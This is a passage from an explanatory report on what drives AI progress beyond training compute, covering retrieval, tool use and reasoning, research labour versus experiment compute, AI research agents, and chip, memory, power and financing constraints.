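Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, found that whether retrieval helps smaller or larger models more depends on how one measures the benefit. They trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters and gave each the five most relevant passages for every question. Retrieval usually raised the probability of the correct answer more in smaller, less trained models, but it raised accuracy on multiple-choice tests more in larger, more trained ones.

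Both results can be true at once. Suppose retrieval raises the probability that a small model assigns to the right answer from 1% to 5%, while its most likely wrong answer has 20%. The model still picks the wrong answer, despite the fivefold increase. For a larger model, the probability of the right answer might rise from 30% to 45%, while its most likely wrong answer stays at 40%. That relative increase is much smaller, but it switches the model to the right answer.

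Singh and colleagues' accuracy results may not conflict with the declining gains that Fang and colleagues measured, because the two studies cover different scales. Singh and colleagues' largest run took about 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is less than the smallest run in the table above. A simple explanation is that models first become better at using the passages, which raises the gain, and later already know more of their contents, which lowers it. The peak in the table fits this account, though the studies used different tests and nobody has measured the whole curve in one experiment.

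In the median case, Singh and colleagues' models got 91% of the largest measured benefit from a datastore with only one token per parameter. For a model with 3 billion parameters, that is 3 billion tokens, or 3% of the largest training set in the study. But the score on SimpleQA depends heavily on whether the datastore contains Wikipedia, so the choice of documents can matter more than their number.

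Retrieval can also reuse the text a model was trained on, so it doesn't have to take text away from training. Models in the upper half of the size range got 72–92% as much benefit from searching their own training data as from searching new documents. A shortage of new text would therefore limit retrieval much less than it would limit pre-training.

Retrieval does depend on training compute in a less obvious way, through the embedding model. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026) notes that retrieval models usually start as pre-trained language models and improve predictably with size and data. Singh and colleagues used an embedding model with 8 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the largest model it served. The gain from retrieval leaves out the compute used to train that embedding model, just as the gain from distillation usually leaves out the compute used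 to train the teacher model. Fang and colleagues used a much smaller embedding model, with 0.6 billion parameters, so their exchange rate probably leaves out less compute.

### Tools and longer reasoning

A model uses a tool by writing a request, such as a calculation or a search query, in an agreed format. Other software carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model is processing. Retrieval can be one of these tools. Fang and colleagues think that commercial "deep research" systems probably work this way, where the model writes its own search queries and uses a lot of inference compute on the results.

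Simple tools take little extra training to add. Davidson and colleagues' 2023 survey covered tools, better prompts and ways of choosing between several answers. It estimated that most individual improvements were equivalent to increasing training compute by 5 to 30 times, and that they required very little additional training. This measure, the compute-equivalent gain, counts only training compute. Many of the techniques also use more compute every time somebody asks a question, so using them in place of larger training runs moves some of the compute use to when the model is run.

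For example, a system can answer a question several times and choose the most common answer, a technique called self-consistency. Fang and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.1 8B with and without retrieval. GPQA in the table is a set of difficult science questions.

| Method | MMLU | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 71.6% | 48.7% | 30.6% |
| Most common of several answers | 75.3% | 55.9% | 31.4% |
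| Retrieval, one answer | 77.7% | 56.8% | 34.8% |
| Retrieval and most common answer | 81.0% | 64.3% | 36.1% |

On MMLU, repeated answers improved the score about as much as 2.1x the training compute would. Retrieval and repeated answers together added 9.4 points, close to the 9.8-point sum of their separate gains. The pattern was similar on the other tests. So the gains from the two techniques overlap little, unlike the gains from some of the changes to the Transformer. Both techniques need inference compute, so a system that combines them uses more of it on every question.

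Reasoning models use inference compute differently, by working through one long chain of steps. Ho and Berg (2025) estimate that early reasoning models brought a gain of about 10x. According to Bengio and colleagues, letting models write more intermediate steps has brought particularly large gains on complex tasks in mathematics, software engineering and science. It helps less on tests of obscure facts, because a model can't work out a stranger's date of birth by thinking for longer. Retrieval helps most on the tasks where reasoning helps least, which is a reason to expect the two to complement each other.

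Developers also train models to reason, using reinforcement learning to make long chains of thought productive. This takes compute, suitable practice environments and a model that already solves some of the tasks. Epoch AI warns that none of the estimates of software progress it reviewed fully captures improvements in post-training. The 10x figure is therefore an estimate for one early group of models and can't be used as a rate for later ones.

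There is little direct evidence on how the benefit of tools changes with model size. Davidson and colleagues noted that larger models gain more from chain-of-thought prompting, and the larger models in Wu and colleagues' experiments learned more from examples placed before a question. A model needs a similar skill to use the result of a search or calculation. Fang and colleagues concluded that when retrieval didn't help, the model had more often ignored the passages than been misled by them. This suggests that better models would get more from the same tool, at least on tasks they can't already do without it.

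Whether tool use helps larger models more depends on how much of the task the tool does. A tool that does the whole task mostly helps weak models. A calculator, for example, can raise a weak model's score on long multiplication from near zero to near perfect, while a strong model that can already multiply has less to gain. But if the model has to plan a dozen searches and judge the results, a stronger model will probably benefit more.

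### When inference can replace training

A developer can often reach the same performance by training a bigger model or by having a smaller one generate more reasoning tokens. Which option uses less compute depends on how many questions the model will answer. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, and generating a token takes about 2.

Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters follows the Chinchilla rule and trains on 2 trillion tokens. With reasoning, it writes 5,000 tokens per answer and performs as well as a larger model that used ten times the training compute but writes only 500 tokens per answer. Under the same rule, the larger model has about 316 billion parameters.

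| Option | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute per answer (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, long reasoning | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| Larger model, short answer | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ |

The smaller model saves 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP in training but uses an extra 6.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per answer, which cancels the saving after about 16 billion answers. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. If each asked ten questions a week and one model answered them all, it would reach 16 billion answers in just over two weeks.

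Long reasoning is therefore a good substitute for training when a company wants to solve a few hard problems, or to know what a bigger model could do before building one. It is expensive when a popular chatbot has to reason at length about every question. A company can reduce the cost by reserving long reasoning for difficult questions. It can also train a small model on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, which Singh and colleagues note can be preferable when demand for inference is high.

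Training and inference compute are substitutes in the example because it holds performance fixed. But a company that wants the best possible system can train a larger model and also let it reason for longer. If larger models make better use of each reasoning step, the two kinds of compute are complements at the frontier, and a limit on one would lower the value of the other.

### How much the surrounding software matters

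The software around a model, often called a harness, can also make a large difference. It passes observations to the model, carries out the model's actions and controls what stays in the model's working text. A long task can produce more text than the model can handle at once, so the harness may have to shorten or discard some of it.

In a retrieval experiment by Fang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B scored 65.7% on SimpleQA when given the passages that the search ranked highest. Adding a second model to re-sort the search results raised the score to 74.0%, with no further training of Llama. The same change added only about one point on MMLU.

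The second model needs inference compute of its own, so the scores alone don't show how much of the improvement came from using more compute and how much from using it better. Converting the improvement into a compute-equivalent gain would also require knowing how much more training Llama would have needed to reach 74.0% with the simpler software.

A weaker model might gain much less from a better harness than a strong one. Suppose success in an unfamiliar game requires a model both to work out the rules and to remember them. A strong model always works out the rules but remembers them only 60% of the time, so a harness that gives it perfect memory raises its score from 60% to 100%. If a weaker model remembers equally well but works out the rules only 10% of the time, the same harness raises its score from 6% to 10%. In this example, the harness complements the abilities that come from training.

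A harness could also help weaker models more. If stronger models learn to keep good notes, they will need less help from the surrounding software, and the difference between harnesses will shrink. Testing a single model can't show which of these possibilities is right. A useful experiment would run several generations of models with the same two harnesses and the same inference budget. It should include models from several developers, since a harness designed for one company's models may suit them unusually well.

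### Which inputs matter most to each driver

Of the three, multimodal training depends most on training compute and retrieval depends least. In the table, 1 marks the strongest dependence on each input. "New data" means material that a developer can't simply reuse from text training. The ranks are judgements, because no study has compared all three on the same models.

| Driver | Training compute | Inference compute | New data | Benefit as models grow |
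|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal training | 1 | 3 | 1 | Some abilities grow; average text scores stay level |
| Tool use and reasoning | 2 | 1 | 2 | Probably grows on complex tasks |
| Retrieval | 3 | 2 | 3 | Seems to rise, then shrink for common knowledge |

The ranking for data is the least certain. Retrieval needs documents, but most of its measured benefit comes from documents that developers already have. Simple tool use needs only a few examples, whereas training a model to reason or to use many tools over a long task takes practice environments that somebody has to build. If the table listed simple tools separately, they would rank below retrieval on both data and inference compute.

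A limit on the size of training runs would therefore affect these drivers differently. Multimodal training would have to compete with text for a fixed training budget. Retrieval would still help, and might help more than it would have helped larger models. Longer reasoning could replace some of the missing training, but not if chips of every kind were scarce, because reasoning uses chips each time someone asks a question.

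## Can researchers and engineers make up for a shortage of compute?

A company short of chips could hire people to find better methods, which would save compute in every later training run. But research takes compute too. A researcher with an idea for a better optimiser trains two small models, one with the change and one without, and may need to repeat the comparison several times because results vary by chance. If the change helps, the researcher tests it on larger models before using it in the next big run, because some gains disappear with scale.

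Good researchers and engineers can save compute by discarding weak ideas before testing them, designing smaller tests and stopping unpromising runs early. It is much less clear how much they can save this way, and the answer differs between research and engineering.

### Engineering gains depend on the hardware

Engineers mostly raise the share of a chip's capacity that does useful work:

useful compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × running time

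Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips actually reach. Engineers raise it by writing faster kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a chip. They also improve the way training is split across many chips, so that the chips spend less time waiting for each other. Catching faults before they ruin a run keeps the chips running for more of the time. There is often plenty of room for improvement. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that pre-training at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, reaches only 15–35% of the chips' peak speed.

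If engineers raise a cluster's speed from 30% to 40% of its peak, and the share of time it runs from 80% to 95%, it does 58% more useful work. That is like receiving another 5,800 chips for a company with 10,000, but only 58 for a company with 100. Making 1% better use of research and development (R&D) compute was worth about $50 million a year to OpenAI at its estimated 2024 spending, but only about $2 million to Z.ai. So companies with more chips have more reason to hire engineers, and compute and engineering talent will tend to be correlated across companies.

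A single company that has lost part of its chip supply can make up for some of the loss through engineering, but only up to a limit. Cunningham and colleagues point out that kernels running at 50% efficiency can improve by at most a factor of two. If compute would otherwise have grown 4x a year, that one-time doubling makes up for six months of growth.

### How the elasticity of substitution matters

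Research has no such obvious ceiling. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe it with an equation like the one that Whitfill and colleagues used, but with labour as a second input:

d*A*/d*t* = θ · *A*^φ · *F*(*K*, *L*)^λ

*A* is again the quality of the algorithms, *K* is experiment compute and *L* is labour. The constant θ sets the overall pace, φ allows for ideas becoming harder to find, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for the losses that occur when many people work in parallel. *F* combines compute and labour into a single measure of research effort:

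*F* = [γ · *K*^ρ + (1 − γ) · *L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here γ is the weight on compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is 1, the formula becomes *K*^γ · *L*^(1 − γ).

The table shows what the formula implies for a company that loses 90% of its experiment compute, if labour and compute initially have equal weight.

| σ | Research effort left with the same staff | Staff needed to restore it |
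|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 46% | 2.5 times as many |
| 1 | 32% | 10 times as many |
| 0.5 | 18% | No number is enough |
| 0 | 10% | No number is enough |

When σ is below 1, compute puts a ceiling on research effort that hiring can't remove.

### Estimating it from prices

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from what AI companies bought as prices changed. If a company always chooses the cheapest mix of labour and compute for its research, then

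ln(*K*/*L*) = σ · ln(*w*/*r*) + constant

where *w* is the wage and *r* the price of compute. Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. If the company responds by doubling its compute per employee, σ is 1. If it increases compute per employee more than that, σ is above 1 and the two are substitutes.

The dataset has 27 observations, each covering one company (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek) in one year between 2014 and 2024. The headcounts include product and operations staff as well as researchers. Wages come partly from company accounts and partly from job postings and salary websites, and the price of compute comes from GPU rental rates.

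Experiment compute was the hardest quantity to find. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of the training compute of each company's models, because a press report gave that ratio for OpenAI's spending in 2024.

The estimate of σ from these data is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Compute became much cheaper relative to labour, and compute per employee rose more than proportionally, so on this estimate the two are strong substitutes.

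### Why counting experiments reverses the result

The equation above treats a FLOP as equally useful for research whatever the size of the leading models. But if researchers have to test ideas at close to the size of the next big model, each useful experiment needs more compute as models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments:

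*E* = *x* · *K*/*T*

*T* is the compute of a frontier training run. The constant *x* accounts for the use of smaller experiments. If an experiment at a thousandth of the frontier scale is informative enough, *x* is 1,000.

An invented example shows how the same purchases can support both conclusions. Over several years, a company's wages double and the price of a FLOP falls to a tenth of its starting level. The company's staff grows 5-fold, while its experiment compute and the size of a frontier training run both grow 2,000-fold.

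| | Input counted in FLOP | Input counted in near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the input's price | One-tenth | 200 times |
| Change in wages relative to that price | 20 times | One-hundredth |
| Change in the input per employee | 400 times | One-fifth |
| Implied σ | 2.0 | 0.35 |

Labour and experiments look like complements. A near-frontier experiment now takes 2,000 times as many FLOP at a tenth of the price each, so it costs 200 times as much. Labour has become 100 times cheaper relative to experiments, yet the number of experiments per employee has fallen only to a fifth, a much smaller drop than we would expect if people could easily replace experiments. Counting compute in FLOP makes labour and compute look like substitutes, because the price per FLOP fell and the company bought far more FLOP per employee, but this ignores the growth in FLOP per experiment.

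Accounting for near-frontier experiments in the real data means adding training compute to the regression. This lowers the estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution, from 2.58 to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that labour and near-frontier experiments are strict complements.

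Whitfill and Wu can't say which version is right. In favour of counting experiments, they note that adding training compute changed the coefficient, which it shouldn't have done if the simpler version were correct. But they also warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. They assumed that experiment compute was always a third of training compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments per company is constant. Once the regression controls for training compute, only headcount can vary with prices. The result therefore mostly reflects how hiring responded to prices, and contains no independent information about experiments.

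The estimate of 2.58 is also fragile. A different way of calculating the price of compute lowers it to 0.89, which is below 1 but not clearly different from it. With only data from 2020 onwards, the estimate is 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67. The estimates that count experiments stay between −0.77 and 0.13 in all the published checks, but some of that stability may come from the assumption of a fixed ratio.

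The data also have the same problem as the historical record of software progress. Compute became cheaper, wages rose and training runs grew over the same years, so it is hard to tell which change companies were responding to. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

### How much compute goes to experiments

Company budgets give a better idea of the scale of experimentation. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. Only about a tenth of this went to final training runs for the models it released. The rest went to trial runs, basic research, synthetic data and models that OpenAI didn't release.

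The estimate relies on press reports of investor documents, which contained projections for the last quarter of the year. OpenAI reported "training" and "research" compute separately, but outsiders don't know how it separates the two, so Epoch AI combined them. By this estimate, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D compute as on final runs, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed a ratio of one third. The difference wouldn't affect their estimates of σ if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

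Denain and Wu made similar estimates for MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

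MiniMax's share depends heavily on a very uncertain estimate for one video model. Without that model's family, the share would be about 12%. The figures also measure spending rather than FLOP. Failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs leave chips idle during research. If OpenAI's other R&D work used chips half as efficiently as its final runs, the final runs would account for about 18% of the FLOP, compared with 9.6% of the spending.

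Companies that trail the frontier should need fewer experiments, because they can copy what has worked elsewhere. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle it. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI judges that borrowed ideas probably can't make up for a tenfold difference in compute. A follower still has to work out which methods matter and then spend perhaps three months on a new training run, while the leaders keep advancing.

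A company could move chips from experiments to final runs if it expected that to produce better models, so such a large share for experiments suggests that companies find them valuable. It doesn't show how well more staff could replace experiments. According to Cunningham and colleagues, when a company minimises its costs, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which output rises when that input grows by 1%. If salaries were a third of a research budget and compute two-thirds, 1% more staff would add about 0.33% to research effort and 1% more compute about 0.67%. This is true for any elasticity of substitution (σ), which starts to matter when the mix changes a lot, as it would in a severe shortage.

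Compute seems to matter more in AI than equipment does in most research. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) studied 151 computer-vision models published between 2012 and 2021, and estimated that a competitive research sector using deep learning would be roughly five times as capital-intensive as current US research in science and engineering. But its data end before the large language models that now use most of the compute.

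### The compute behind past innovations

The choice between Whitfill and Wu's two versions depends on whether useful experiments have to grow as fast as frontier models. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides some evidence. Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and added up the compute for all the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. He also recorded hardware capacity, the number of operations per second that the researchers' chips could perform.

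Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the compute required grew 2.53x a year (95% interval: 1.86x to 3.38x). Hardware capacity grew 2.14x a year. Compute per dollar improved only about 1.3x a year, so cheaper chips can't explain all of the growth.

If useful experiments had to use a fixed fraction of the compute of a frontier run, their compute should have grown about 4x a year, as the training compute of notable models did. It grew more slowly, so experiments became larger but shrank by about a third a year relative to frontier runs. This suggests an answer between the two versions, in which experiments need more compute as models grow, but less than proportionally. The evidence is indirect, because researchers with plenty of chips may run larger experiments than they need.

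An idea from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, spread to much larger models. According to METR (2026), a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. One of the earliest records introduced Muon, an optimiser that developers later used in the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Researchers still had to check that Muon worked at that scale.

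Barnett calculated that about half of the 36 innovations needed no more compute than the training of GPT-2 in 2019. About half would also have been possible with eight H100s, powerful chips introduced in 2022. That half includes the Transformer, whose inventors used eight much older chips. Because this count gives the Transformer the same weight as a minor adjustment, the half that remained possible might have supplied much more than half of the benefit.

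Barnett's method leaves out failed experiments, the earlier research each paper built on, and most later tests of whether an idea still helps at scale. It also excludes post-training and the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It therefore underestimates the compute that innovations required. But researchers facing a limit would probably run smaller tests and stop weak ones sooner. Barnett concludes that compute limits alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically unless they were very strict. If the trends continue, though, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP and the equivalent of 1,000 H100s.

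A quarter of the innovations took very little total compute to develop, but many of these still required a lot of hardware. For example, ZeRO is a method of dividing the memory needed for training among many chips. Testing it didn't require training whole models, but it did take hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s. A researcher with eight chips can run an ordinary experiment for longer, but can't easily find out how software behaves on fifty. A company therefore needs the hardware both to develop this kind of improvement and to benefit from it.

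### Staff and compute have grown together

Cunningham and colleagues cite two sets of estimates in which headcount at leading AI companies grew 2–3x a year from 2022 to 2025. Compute spending has grown at least as fast. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth at 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

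These totals include chips that serve customers. OpenAI's R&D compute spending seems to have grown more slowly, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Because compute also got cheaper, the amount used for R&D grew perhaps 2.3x, close to the growth in staff. The compute available to each researcher may therefore have changed little, though the headcounts include many people who don't do research.

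Companies have thus hired more people as their compute has grown. None of these figures come from a company that had to replace lost chips with people, so they can't show how well that would work.

### AI researchers also need chips

AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks such as writing and testing code on their own, offer another source of labour. Whitfill and Wu add them to human labour:

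*L* = *H* + *A* · *K*ᵢ/*c*

*H* is the number of human researchers, *K*ᵢ is inference compute and *c* is the compute needed to run one AI researcher. If a company's chips can run 1,000 AI researchers and its algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run 2,000. The equation assumes that an AI researcher can fully replace a human one.

AI agents make research labour easier to expand but tie it to the supply of chips. Suppose AI systems did all of a company's research and the company lost 90% of its chips, cutting agents and experiments equally. Its research effort would fall to 10% of its former level, whatever the value of σ. With a human workforce and a σ of 2.58, it would have kept 46%, because it would still have all its staff. AI labour removes some of the protection that human staff provide in a shortage, and it increases the correlation between research labour and experiment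 compute because both depend on the same hardware.

Companies have started to use much more of this labour. Cunningham and colleagues quote a statement by OpenAI, which they trace to the launch post for *GPT‑5.6* (2026), that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The statement doesn't give the starting share, but it must have been 1% or less, because a share can't exceed 100%. A rise from 0.01% to 1% would leave many more chips for experiments than a rise from 0.5% to 50%.

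Greater use doesn't show how much the agents contributed, either. In another July 2026 post, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had completed several efficiency improvements autonomously, as part of work to get more output from the same hardware. But in the GPT-5.6 system card, a report on the models' abilities and risks, OpenAI rated all the GPT-5.6 models below its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

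### How far spending on agents goes

In a study published in July, METR (2026) directly measured the returns to this kind of labour. It defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a human achieve the same improvement on an optimisation problem. The agent is better value below that budget, and the human is better value above it. Finding the horizon requires curves showing how performance rises with spending for both agents and people.

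METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, to estimate how much human work an improvement takes. It interviewed two of the contest's most active contributors and asked a language model to estimate the effort behind past records. Both methods suggested that a further 1% reduction in training time takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. METR calls these estimates highly uncertain. The effort per improvement had stayed stable over time, which is surprising because easy improvements should run out.

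METR then ran agents on the training code as it stood in March 2026, when a run took about 86 seconds. After spending more than $10,000, it estimated horizons between $0 and $3,000. Two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, appeared to make progress, but their improvements disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 found real improvements. METR thinks the contest's maintainer would accept about 70% of the best models' contributions.

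At the estimated human rate, $3,000 buys a speed-up of about 1.2% and $10,000 buys about 4%. An agent with a horizon of $3,000 would match a human at $3,000 and fall behind at $10,000. METR's explanation is that if an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, it quickly finds the ones within its reach, and a second copy mostly finds the same ones. This conflicts with Whitfill and Wu's assumption that AI labour simply adds to human labour. The agents METR tested replaced people for a small part of the work, after which further spending on them achieved little.

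Experiments, rather than the agents' own work, made up around 70–90% of the cost of most runs, although each test trained a tiny model for less than two minutes. If experiments were 80% of a $10,000 run, making the agent's labour free would save only $2,000. Part of the experiments' cost came from METR's set-up, which gave agents continuous access to a group of powerful chips that they probably used inefficiently. METR expects a better set-up to cut the cost without greatly changing the horizons or the largest speed-up the agents reached. The comparison may also favour people somewhat, because the $2,500 estimate covers only their labour.

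The Decoder compares the horizons with the total human effort on the contest, estimated at $250,000, and notes that METR didn't test newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. The study also didn't measure people and agents working together, which could give better results than either alone. Developers may also have trained their models on the contest. A model trained this way would do well at first and then improve little, which would make its horizon misleadingly short.

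Agents will probably help most where tests need little compute. METR expects this to include some work on post-training and inference, whereas researchers may need millions of dollars of compute to learn how a new pre-training algorithm performs at the frontier. Faster kernels also need little compute to test, but the total gain from them is limited. If agents mainly speed up this kind of engineering, they could get considerably more work out of a company's existing chips for a while, but further progress would then depend on larger experiments again.

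## Which chips, power and money do all the drivers share?

Training runs, experiments, synthetic data, long reasoning and AI agents all use AI chips, so a limit on chip supply affects all of them. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes the long chain of suppliers behind these chips. Companies such as Nvidia and Google design them, and TSMC, based in Taiwan, makes nearly all of them using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies the processor with data and is the most expensive component. TSMC joins the memory and the processor in one package. The finished chips then need a data centre and electricity, and somebody has to pay for it all in advance.

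Output grows only as fast as the slowest of these steps. Money can relieve shortages at some steps within months, but at others only after several years.

### Chips and memory

Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. An older Epoch AI estimate of 3.3x a year, a doubling about every seven months, measures growth in the total stock of chips since 2022, so it includes 2023, when quarterly additions grew at about 6x a year. If additions keep growing 2.5x a year, growth in the stock will slow towards the same rate.

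There is some evidence of a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Single quarters vary a lot. In the third quarter of 2026, the computing capacity of Google's TPU chip shipments doubled from the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips once suppliers deliver them and rates them at their theoretical peak speed, so its figures exceed the capacity in use.

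Some components of an AI chip have been scarcer than others. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers used about 12% of the world's output of advanced processors, but more than 90% of its HBM and of the advanced packaging that joins the two. The designers could get more processors by outbidding phone makers for existing factory capacity, but they were already using nearly all the packaging and HBM, so making more chips required new capacity. Packaging capacity grew quickly, from 13,000–16,000 wafers (silicon discs that each hold many chips) a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later. By late 2025, HBM was perhaps the tightest constraint.

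Memory makers expect the shortage to last for years. In March 2026, Chey Tae-won, the chairman of SK Hynix's parent group, said that securing more wafers takes at least four to five years and that supply would fall more than 20% short through 2030, according to Digital Watch's *Memory chip shortage could last until 2030, SK chairman warns*. In July, SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, predicted that the shortage would be worst in 2027, according to *SK Hynix CEO sees worst memory shortage in 2027* (Yang and Li). He told Reuters that the shortage showed no clear signs of easing, TweakTown reported. In late August, as SK Hynix began building an HBM plant in Indiana, it said that the risk of a glut had fallen, according to *There Are No Signs of a Memory Downturn* (Lee, 2026).

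SK Hynix benefits from forecasts of a lasting shortage because they support its prices. In March it was also considering listing its shares in the United States, according to Reuters' *SK Group chairman says wafer shortage to last until 2030* (2026). Prices are better evidence than these forecasts that the shortage was real, since demand for AI chips in 2025 also drove up the price of memory for phones, cars and games consoles. But this doesn't show that the shortage will last until 2030.

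### Data centres and electricity

According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since 2024 (about 3.3x a year), and the record for electrical power has doubled every ten months (about 2.3x a year). The ratio of these annual growth rates, about 1.4, matches the roughly 40% a year by which leading chips have become more energy-efficient. More efficient chips therefore slow the growth in electricity use but do not stop it.

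Electricity demand also rises with spending on chips. Chips have improved at about the same rate in computation per watt and in computation per dollar, so a dollar spent on chips still adds about as much power demand as it used to. By late 2025, AI data centres had a total power capacity of tens of gigawatts, comparable to peak demand in New York state.

A large data centre needs a big grid connection, permits and electrical equipment, and sites that already have these are scarce. Anthropic's current expansion uses five sites from several developers. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains this as a way to build in parallel instead of waiting for one company to prepare every site.

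It is less clear that electricity already limits the total number of chips in use. The largest data centres have gone from empty land to operation in under two years. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (May 2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, identifies chip production as a binding constraint on the expansion. As long as chips are scarcer than powered sites, a delayed grid connection mostly means that chips go to another site. That could change, and Bengio and colleagues list energy and data among the bottlenecks that might slow progress before 2030.

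### Money

Spending on AI chips and data centres will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Much of it comes from the largest cloud companies, whose capital spending has grown about 70% a year. In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. To keep increasing their spending after that, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares.

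So far, lenders have been willing to finance chips and data centres. Anthropic announced a $50 billion construction plan in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan: $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's chips and $15.2 billion for the five data centres. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, agreed to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Most of this protected debt pays 5.75% interest. The other $4.5 billion of chip debt, which is unprotected and repaid last, pays 8.5%. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

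The Information reports the opposite view, that capital rather than compute has become the main bottleneck, in an article on a panel of executives from the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. Both views may be right for different companies. A smaller cloud company may be unable to borrow enough to order chips, while one with strong backers can borrow enough but then has to wait for delivery.

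Broadcom's guarantee would protect lenders better if Anthropic alone failed than if the whole industry slumped. In a slump, Anthropic might stop paying just as its used chips lost their resale value and Broadcom's own sales fell. Google, which gave similar support to the data-centre loans, earns money from many other businesses but would also lose AI revenue. A fall in investment could therefore spread quickly among companies that seem to be separate sources of money.

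### Sharing a fixed stock of chips

Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains that AI companies often have to buy capacity before they know how much their customers will use. They also can't add much at short notice. TSMC makes the processors about 16 weeks before the finished chips ship. Installing them has then taken up to three months, although CoreWeave had cut this to weeks by late 2025. So within a quarter, a company has a roughly fixed stock of chips to divide among its uses.

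Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses 40 of them to serve customers. If demand rises and customers need 55, the other uses together fall from 60 units to 45, a loss of 25%. The table shows two ways of dividing this loss and what happens if the total later grows to 250 units while customers keep their larger share. The starting split is invented.

| Use | Start | Same quarter, equal percentage cuts | Same quarter, training run protected | A year later, 250 units |
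|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 40 | 55 | 55 | 137.5 |
| Experiments | 30 | 22.5 | 18.75 | 56.25 |
| Training runs | 20 | 15 | 20 | 37.5 |
| Generating data | 10 | 7.5 | 6.25 | 18.75 |

If the company does not interrupt its training run, experiments and data generation each lose 37.5% of their compute. This sets back the algorithms and data for the next model, even though the current model finishes on time. If total compute grows 2.5x a year, the other uses recover their original 60 units after just under four months, when the total reaches 133 units. After a year, every use has more compute than it started with.

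The compute that any one use receives is

*x* = *s* · *K*

where *K* is the company's total compute and *s* is the share that goes to this use. A rise in *K* lifts every use. But the shares always add up to 1, so if one rises, at least one other has to fall. Over a quarter, most of the movement comes from the shares and pushes the uses apart. Over several years the total matters more, because shares can rise only so far. In the example, giving every chip to training would multiply its compute by five, and the company could do that only once. Growth of 2.5x a year multiplies it by more than six in two years.

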